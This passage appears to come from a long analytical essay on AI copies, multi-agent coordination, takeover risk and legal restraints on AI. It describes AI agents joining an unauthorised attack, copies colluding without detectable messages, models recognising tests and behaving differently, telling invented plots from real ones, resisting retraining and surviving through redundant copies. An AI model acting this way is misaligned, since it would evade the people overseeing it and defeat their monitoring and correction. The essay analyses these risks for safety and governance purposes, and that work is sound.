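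The copies became more accurate after a debate, but they improved about as much when they only reviewed their own answers. Most of the gain therefore came from reconsidering rather than from anything another copy told them. Only teams that mixed different models exceeded the limit on variety. Bertalanič and Fortuna worked mainly with small open models, so larger ones might benefit more from debate.

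These results count against using copies as a jury, but they matter much less when somebody can check the answer. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the Colombian legal questions, and a reliable test would have picked out its answer. Similarly, if a thousand copies search for a proof and a computer can verify proofs, only one copy needs to succeed.

A flaw that all the copies share is also a security problem. A false argument that persuades one copy may persuade them all, and an instruction that an attacker has hidden in a document may fool them all too. In a company of people, at least a few would probably be suspicious.

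### When a team does worse than one agent

Even agents with the same training can interfere with each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every arrangement had roughly the same total amount of computation available.

Teams did best at financial analysis, where different agents could research regulation, company filings and the news at the same time. A team with a coordinator succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a single agent. Teams did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where a team whose members worked separately succeeded 17 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for a single agent.

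A single agent building a stone wall in the game looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team with a coordinator assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, an inventory check to another and the crafting to a third. The lookup took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so the team created two unnecessary jobs and then had to report on them.

Coordination overhead, the extra work that a team did compared with a single agent, ranged from 58 percent for teams whose agents never communicated to 515 percent for teams whose agents had a coordinator and also talked to each other directly. Copying an agent avoids the need to train a new worker, but the copy still has to be told what the others have done.

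The equal budgets make the comparison fair, but they also make it less relevant to a takeover or a research programme. An AI project that doubled its number of copies might also double its computing power, leaving each copy with as much time to think as before. The study also used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. Its formula for predicting performance explained only about 37 percent of the variation.

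Mert Cemri and colleagues, whose work Kim and colleagues cite, had already catalogued 14 ways in which such teams fail. Some are mistakes in designing the team, such as unclear roles, and others are failures to check the result. In the rest, agents ignore what another agent has said, keep useful information to themselves, or guess when they should ask, as office workers sometimes do.

Shared memory could in principle prevent many of these failures, but most teams of agents today communicate by sending messages, which leave out some information. According to earlier work that Kim and colleagues cite, agents' understanding of their situation overlapped by only 34 percent after ten interactions.

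Sharing more would also have a drawback, because copies that see everything the others see will tend to reach the same conclusions. Copies that work separately may notice different things, but they then have to explain them to each other. Human organisations face the same choice, though an AI system could switch between the two approaches from one hour to the next. It might let a thousand copies explore separately in the morning and merge what they had learned in the afternoon.

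Genewein and colleagues think present AI teams gain mostly from working in parallel rather than from specialising, since the "specialists" are often the same general model given different instructions. They leave open whether a group of near-identical models can achieve more than its members could separately.

### Copies that work for different people

Grace's example of copies working for rival firms showed that identical training does not guarantee identical goals. When a chess program plays against itself, both sides run the same code, but each tries to beat the other. They have the same goal only in the sense that both aim for "my side" to win, and "my side" is White for one and Black for the other.

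In much of what AI companies sell, copies of the same model work for different people. For example, one copy may help a tenant write to her landlord while another helps the landlord reply.

But a model may also have tendencies that do not depend on its user. Two barristers from the same chambers can sincerely argue opposite sides of a case and still both oppose a law that would cut barristers' fees. Copies of a model might likewise serve the tenant and the landlord faithfully but all resist being retrained. Whether they would cooperate with each other depends on how strong this common goal is compared with their instructions.

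There is little direct evidence on whether copies of a model are loyal to each other. Researchers could test this by giving copies conflicting assignments and a chance to help each other against their users' interests. They would also need to test pairs of unrelated models, because loyalty to a copy would otherwise be hard to tell from ordinary politeness.

### Coordination that nobody planned

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face in July 2026.

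In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes that she had expected something much smaller. She had thought that a few agents might have escaped separately, or that OpenAI had deliberately set up a test with several agents, but neither was true. Large numbers of agents can evidently start working together even when nobody has asked them to and their developer meant to keep them apart. Anyone who relies on separation to prevent coordination now has to show that the separation works.

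The incident is much weaker evidence about whether agents would unite behind a lasting goal of their own. Cotra describes their strategies as ambitious forms of cheating, and agents that all want to pass a test have a reason to cooperate even if they care about nothing else. About 500 agents did not join the attack. The attack also came to light within weeks, so it doesn't show that AI systems can keep a large conspiracy secret. It also doesn't show what copies would do if they served users with opposing interests.

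### One mind or a society of minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people to live among hundreds of billions of AI agents, organised much as people are now. They call the picture of a single enormous mind that improves itself until it dominates everything "almost certainly wrong".

Their main argument for this is that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the whole system did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. They also report that models trained only to reason accurately begin to imitate a debate, with different voices that question and correct each other. When the researchers strengthened this behaviour, the models reasoned better.

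If Evans and colleagues are right, institutions are a good precedent for AI because AI would consist of institutions. They suggest giving AI agents fixed roles, like those of judge, lawyer and juror in a court. A court works with any competent people in these roles, so the roles matter more than who fills them.

This forecast is more confident than the evidence warrants. Human intelligence may have grown through social organisation because humans could not enlarge or copy their brains, and AI has neither limit. A model that debates internally could also still be a single agent, just as a person who argues with herself before deciding is still one person.

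The comparison with a court also leaves out correlated errors. A trial protects the defendant partly because the judge, the lawyers and the jurors are different people. If they were all copies of one model, they could play their roles perfectly and still overlook the same thing. Evans and colleagues want governments to have AI systems with values of their own, which could check companies' systems. But Kohli's nine AI judges came from seven developers and were still worth only about two independent ones, so systems with different owners may not be independent enough.

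Genewein and colleagues are less certain how AI will be organised. They say it could be a very large collective of similar agents that continually share what they know, much like the Borg in *Star Trek*, or a market of diverse specialists. They also think a fully automated corporation might form a group agent.

The number of minds therefore matters less than it seems. A million copies with a common goal and a way to act on it would be a single group agent, probably more unified than any company, while a million agents bargaining for different owners would be more like an economy. The same model could fit either description, depending on what its copies want and how people connect them.

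### Conspiracies and coups

If AI systems wanted to take power from people, they would have to collude without anyone noticing, unless one of them could do it alone. People find this kind of collusion very hard.

A modern soldier can kill far more people than a soldier with a sword could, but no single soldier can take over a country. He needs the help of many others, and he can't safely ask for it because anyone he approaches might report him. Those who agree have shown that they are willing to betray an oath, so he has reason to doubt their promises to him.

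The Soviet coup of August 1991 shows that even people at the top can fail to get others to cooperate. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, and they had tanks in central Moscow. But commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, some soldiers changed sides, and the coup collapsed in three days.

Coordination matters less when the difference in power is very large. Francisco Pizarro began his conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 men, although he also had local allies, and disease and civil war had already weakened the empire. The argument from coups is therefore less reassuring if AI systems are vastly more capable than people, rather than only somewhat more capable.

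It also assumes that the plotters can't be sure of each other. Copies may have less of that problem, because the similarity that makes them a poor jury also lets each one judge whether another would join a plot by considering what it would do itself. Suppose that each of 500 agents has a 1 percent chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1 percent. If they are so alike that they all decide the same way, the chance is 99 percent.

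Copies of an AI might not need to communicate to coordinate. Human plotters have to agree on a time, and investigators can intercept their messages. Copies that reason alike could all respond to the same public event, such as an announcement that their company will replace them, without sending anything a monitor could catch. But each would have to be confident that the others had noticed the event and understood it the same way, and copies with different instructions and memories might not.

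Similarity between copies also helps people guard against a plot. A company can invite fresh copies of its model to join invented plots as many times as it likes, and what it learns about one copy applies to the rest. A general can't keep testing a colonel's loyalty this way, because the colonel would remember earlier tests. A copy that receives a real invitation then has to consider that it may be another test. But a capable model might learn to tell invented plots from real ones, in which case every copy could pass the tests and still join a real plot.

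A different model used as the monitor would be less likely to share the plotters' goals. The studies of correlated errors suggest that even a model from another company may have some of the same blind spots as the model it monitors, but if it didn't share the plotters' goals, it would still report whatever it did notice.

Making AI systems more cooperative could therefore increase or reduce the danger. Agents that keep their promises and consider each other's interests would work together more effectively, whether on assigned tasks or in a plot. A company would want them to cooperate readily on the work people gave them but to be suspicious of each other in everything else.

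## What restrained institutions and whether it would restrain AI

People restrain companies and governments mostly by threatening to take away something the institution needs or something the people in charge want to keep. Each kind of threat works only under certain conditions, and AI systems meet some of these conditions much better than others:

| Restraint | How it works on an institution | What it presupposes | Whether an AI system meets the condition |
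|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability of officers | Courts imprison the people who made the decision | A body to lock up and a fear of prison | No, though its makers and operators do |
| Fines and seizure | Courts take money or property | Assets and a wish to keep them | Not at present, though its owner does |
| Dissolution | Authorities revoke a charter or licence | A single legal existence that a court can end | Only if people can find and delete every copy |
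| Competition and rival coalitions | Others outbid, outvote or fight it | Rivals of similar strength | Perhaps, if the rivals are also AI systems |
| Dependence on workers and suppliers | They refuse to work or deliver | No substitute for them | Yes for now, because people supply its chips, power and repairs |
| Divided powers | One branch blocks another | Branches with separate interests | Possibly, but similar models may fail together |
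| Audit and publicity | Outsiders inspect the records, and courts, customers or voters respond | Honest records and the same behaviour when nobody is watching | Its records can be fuller, but it may recognise a test |

### Prison, fines and closure

The threat of prison can restrain a company because the people who make its decisions can be imprisoned. Since 2002, for example, American chief executives have had to certify their companies' accounts, and one who wilfully signs a false certificate risks up to 20 years in prison. A court can't imprison an AI model, though it can still punish the developer or operator. But a conviction usually depends on what that person knew, and an executive who has left a decision to an AI can more easily claim ignorance of it.

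Fines work only on someone who has enough to lose. Suppose a company can save $10 million by dumping waste, and inspectors have a 1 in 10 chance of catching it. If it cares only about money, a fine has to exceed $100 million to deter it. If the company has only $50 million, it can't pay a fine large enough to deter it.

An AI that owns nothing cannot pay damages, whatever it does. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, uses this point to argue against proposals to make AI systems legal persons. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should compensate the people it injures, but holding the car liable would be "an empty formality" if it had no money. Engineers could also use the machine to avoid responsibility, as shareholders sometimes use a company.

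Closing a company can be a very effective restraint. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about 85,000 employees when American prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice in 2002. Clients left, it stopped auditing public companies within months, and it had almost vanished by the time the Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005. Deleting an AI model would be even simpler if one company held the only copy, but anyone with a stolen or published copy could keep running it.

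In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Kolt (2026) discusses penalties aimed at AI agents themselves, such as disabling them, modifying them or confiscating their assets. Kolt sees three difficulties. Developers may not want to build in penalties that could cost them business. People may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves. And the threat may not deter an AI whose motives are unlike those of a person or a company. Legislators could deal with the first difficulty by making such penalties compulsory, but legislation can't solve the other two.

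### Rivals, suppliers and separate branches

States often leave each other alone because each fears the damage the other could do. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that this kind of deterrence requires roughly comparable power, which people might not have against a far more capable AI.

Other AI systems might be strong enough to restrain a superhuman AI. Cappelen and colleagues offer a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose a superhuman AI has a 30 percent chance of sharing human aims. If there is only one such AI, humanity has a 30 percent chance of survival. If there are many, about 30 percent of them will share human aims, and if the AIs bargain instead of fighting, that group might secure about 30 percent of the world's resources. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 30 percent of the resources to a 30 percent chance of getting them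 all.

Cappelen and colleagues also explain how this could fail. The AIs might fight each other, the hostile ones might find it easy to destroy humanity even with friendly ones around, and the friendly ones might be weaker because safety measures had reduced their abilities. The model assumes that the AIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. If developers train them all in similar ways, nearly all of them might share human aims or nearly none, and having many would be little safer than having one.

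Dependence on suppliers is probably the strongest restraint on AI today. A model needs chips, electricity and people to repair the data centre, so a power company could stop it without understanding how it thinks. But the supplier has to know something is wrong, and an AI might not have to reveal its purpose to the people who work for it. Kolt mentions websites where AI agents can already hire people to do things in the physical world. This dependence would also weaken as robots took over the work.

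Dividing power works when each branch of government has its own reasons to resist the others. A judge may block a minister partly to defend the authority of the court. Developers could divide an AI's work similarly, with one system proposing an action, another approving it and a third holding the passwords. But Kolt warns that agents drafting laws and agents judging cases might run on the same model, and would then share its values and mistakes.

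The separation between making rules and obeying them is already incomplete for AI, because several Claude models helped draft the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. Anthropic invited them to contribute and human employees were also among the authors, so this isn't evidence that the models were scheming. But if a company helped write the law that governs it, most people would want to know what it had contributed.

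### Tests that the subject can recognise

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could detect emissions tests and reduce pollution during them. Researchers had noticed the problem by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. The scandal cost the company more than $30 billion, and several employees went to prison. The road tests only uncovered the fraud, and punishing it depended on Volkswagen having money to lose and employees who could be imprisoned.

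AI models may be able to cheat in the same way without being programmed to. According to Kolt, current agents often detect evaluations and behave differently during them. Monitoring a model during ordinary use is the equivalent of the road test. It should catch a model that misbehaves regularly, but not one that behaves well until a single important opportunity arises.

In other ways, an AI is easier to audit than a company. Investigators can record everything it reads and writes, and test fresh copies as often as they like. List supports an "ethical black box" that would record a system's internal state, like the flight recorder on an aircraft. The recorder would be most useful if people were still able to investigate after an accident.

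### How long companies and states last

Most companies eventually disappear, so a bad one may not last long. In *The mortality of companies*, Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015) studied more than 25,000 companies that were publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. About half stopped reporting sales within ten years of first appearing in the records. Estimates of this half-life ranged from 7 to 12 years, depending on the method.

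The risk hardly depended on a company's age. If the half-life is always ten years, the chance of lasting *t* years is:

S = 0.5^(t/10)

This gives a 25 percent chance of lasting 20 years, a 3 percent chance of lasting 50, and a 0.1 percent chance of lasting a century. The rule probably fails for some very old companies. Using a somewhat higher death rate, Daepp and colleagues calculated that of 100 million companies, about 4,500 would last a century and none would last two. But the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi was founded in 578 and lasted until its liquidation in 2006.

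These disappearances were rarely a punishment. Mergers and acquisitions caused 45 percent of them, while bankruptcy and liquidation together caused 8 percent. After a merger, the same people may go on doing the same work for a new owner.

Companies may also be disappearing sooner than they used to. In a study of nearly 32,000 listed American firms, described by Carrier Management (2018), those that joined the stock market in the 1960s had a 50 percent chance of reaching their twentieth anniversary, compared with 20 percent for those that joined in the 1990s. Some of the difference could come from older records that leave out failed companies, a problem that Daepp and colleagues suspected in their own data.

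States can last much longer. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues of 324 premodern states from the past five thousand years, found that some lasted for millennia. Ancient Chinese dynasties had an upper limit of around 300 years. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) reports that a state's risk of ending rose steeply during its first two centuries and then levelled off. A human's risk of dying, by contrast, doubles every six or seven years. People living under a bad state could therefore wait far too long for it to end, even if it has an ordinary lifespan.

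Software doesn't age in the same way, because a copy of a file is as good as the original. Suppose an AI keeps five copies of itself in different places, and each has a 10 percent chance of being lost in any year, independently of the others. The chance of losing all five in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, so if the AI replaces lost copies every year, it has a 99.9 percent chance of lasting a century.

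So far, most AI models have had shorter working lives than most companies, because developers soon replace them with better ones. But this depends on developers being able to retire them. A model that escaped their control would have no natural lifespan, so people could not wait for it to die, as they did with Stalin and Mao. Its goals might also survive in a successor it had helped train.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if people constantly destroy AIs and replace them with better ones, an AI's desire to preserve itself is more likely to lead to catastrophe.

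### Who should pay for the damage

List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI to make high-stakes decisions, for example in medicine or war, only if the AI is a moral agent or somebody else accepts liability for what it does. A moral agent in his sense can judge whether an action is right or wrong and act on that judgement. It must also have the information it needs and control over its choices. List would demand much the same of powerful companies, many of which already have ethics committees.

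Where nobody can build such a system, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for any harm even if they were careful. The AI's representatives might also need insurance or enough money to cover compensation.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published reply to List, argues that requiring machines to have moral agency would keep useful ones off the market. A diagnostic system might make fewer mistakes than doctors long before it could reason about ethics, and regulators could test it and withdraw it if it proved dangerous. The reply also calls strict liability unfair because it makes people pay for harm that, by assumption, was not fully their fault. A company's board has some control over the company, but there may be nobody with similar control over a system that keeps learning after it is sold. For medical AI, the reply prefers no-fault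 insurance, which compensates patients without blaming anyone.

The objection about diagnosis is convincing for tools whose mistakes people can count and correct. Insurance is a weaker answer because it gives a developer little reason to be careful unless riskier products carry higher premiums. Neither insurance nor strict liability does much to prevent the worst disasters. A developer worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, whether it causes $100 billion of damage or $10 trillion, and if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to compensate.

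### Legal duties and legal rights for AI

Another approach is to build AI agents that obey the law even when nobody could punish them. Kolt contrasts two attitudes to the law. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of a "bad man" who cares only about penalties, whereas the philosopher H. L. A. Hart described people who treat the law as a standard for judging their own conduct. An AI with the second attitude would not need a body, money or a fear of loss to obey the law.

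Some scholars would give AI agents legal duties, which would require adapting ideas such as intent and reasonable care. It may be simpler to design agents that refrain from anything that would be illegal if a person did it. Kolt reports that telling an agent to comply with the law sometimes improves its behaviour, though nobody knows how to give it Hart's attitude reliably. It is also hard to distinguish an agent that respects the law from one that only appears to. An AI that dependably respected the law would already be safe in many ways, so this approach requires solving much of the problem that legal restraints were meant to help solve.

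Laws made for people may also have gaps that a more capable agent could exploit. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagined giving an AI the world's financial data, all its laws and the goal of "maximum profit legally". Schneier expected it to find loopholes that people would never notice.

The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein want to give AI systems some rights, such as making contracts and owning property. An AI that can keep what it earns has a reason to go on trading with people instead of fighting them.

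For example, suppose an AI values successfully seizing power at 100 and failing at 0, and has a 40 percent chance of success. An attempt is then worth 40 to it. If it has no rights, and its owners can take its earnings or delete it, cooperating might be worth only 10, so it will try to seize power. If it can own property and enforce contracts, cooperating might be worth 50, so it won't. But if its chance of success rises to 80 percent, an attempt is worth 80, and it will try even with these rights. These rights therefore help most while an AI is still too weak to be confident of winning.

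Legal rights could also make AI more powerful. Kolt notes that the legal recognition of companies produced powerful organisations that could shape the law for their own purposes, and AI systems with broad rights might do the same. AI systems without rights might also shape the law if companies and governments let them draft and enforce it.

### Laws that act on the developers

The main laws to come out of this debate so far apply to companies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher. An Illinois audit law passed in 2026 also applies to developers. California's law on frontier AI and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both refer to models doing things that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did them.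 Under both laws, though, the developer has to follow the rules and pay the penalties.

This is sensible as long as developers have assets to lose and can control their models. The size of the penalty matters too. A company with annual revenue of $50 billion could face a European fine of up to $1.5 billion, while the maximum under California's law is $1 million per violation. Both laws give developers a reason to control their AI but not the ability to do so, and fining a company would not stop a model that had escaped its control.

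### Whether cleverer agents are harder to control

A developer trying to control an AI has a principal-agent problem, as the East India Company's directors had with their officials in Bengal. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers the economic theory of such problems a good framework for dealing with many of the risks of AI agents. Robin Hanson thinks the theory is also a reason to worry less.

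Hanson's essay *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) replies to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profits or a low number of complaints, while people gradually lose control of society. Hanson took this to mean that as AI became more capable, people would lose so much to their agents that they would end up worse off. He found no support for that in economics. Agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate, but economists had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are still modest.

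He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing an adviser to manage the kingdom. It is far from obvious that the child would do better with a stupid adviser than a clever one.

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson answered that these models assume limits that AI may not have. In most of them, the employer knows every action the agent could take, while many fears about AI concern actions nobody has thought of. The models also assume that courts can enforce contracts, and they rarely make the agent more intelligent than the employer. After an extensive search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the employer was less rational than the agent. Hanson maintained that such models do not show huge extra losses.

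When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano what he had meant, he said his scenario did not require AI systems to take an unusually large share from their employers. The systems might take an ordinary share for many years, become rich and influential, and later use that influence against people. The economic models measure how much an agent can take, but not how it later uses the money.

Hanson seems right that intelligence alone does not make an agent harder to manage. But his own list of what makes agents troublesome includes hidden actions and easy coordination, and AI systems could have an advantage in both. The theory is therefore more reassuring about AI that people can monitor and courts can reach than about AI that could escape monitoring and the courts.

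The young monarch is also a less comforting precedent, because a king's protector could seize power himself. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483. His uncle Richard, a capable administrator who was supposed to protect him, took the throne within three months, and Edward disappeared. One case proves little, and adult kings lost their thrones too, so a fair test would compare how often child and adult rulers lost power to their own advisers.

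Carlier and Davidson suggested that guards who killed their own leaders might be a closer parallel to AI than the employees in economists' models. In 1984, two of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards shot and killed her. They did not need to be cleverer than she was, because they were armed and she had let them stand close to her.
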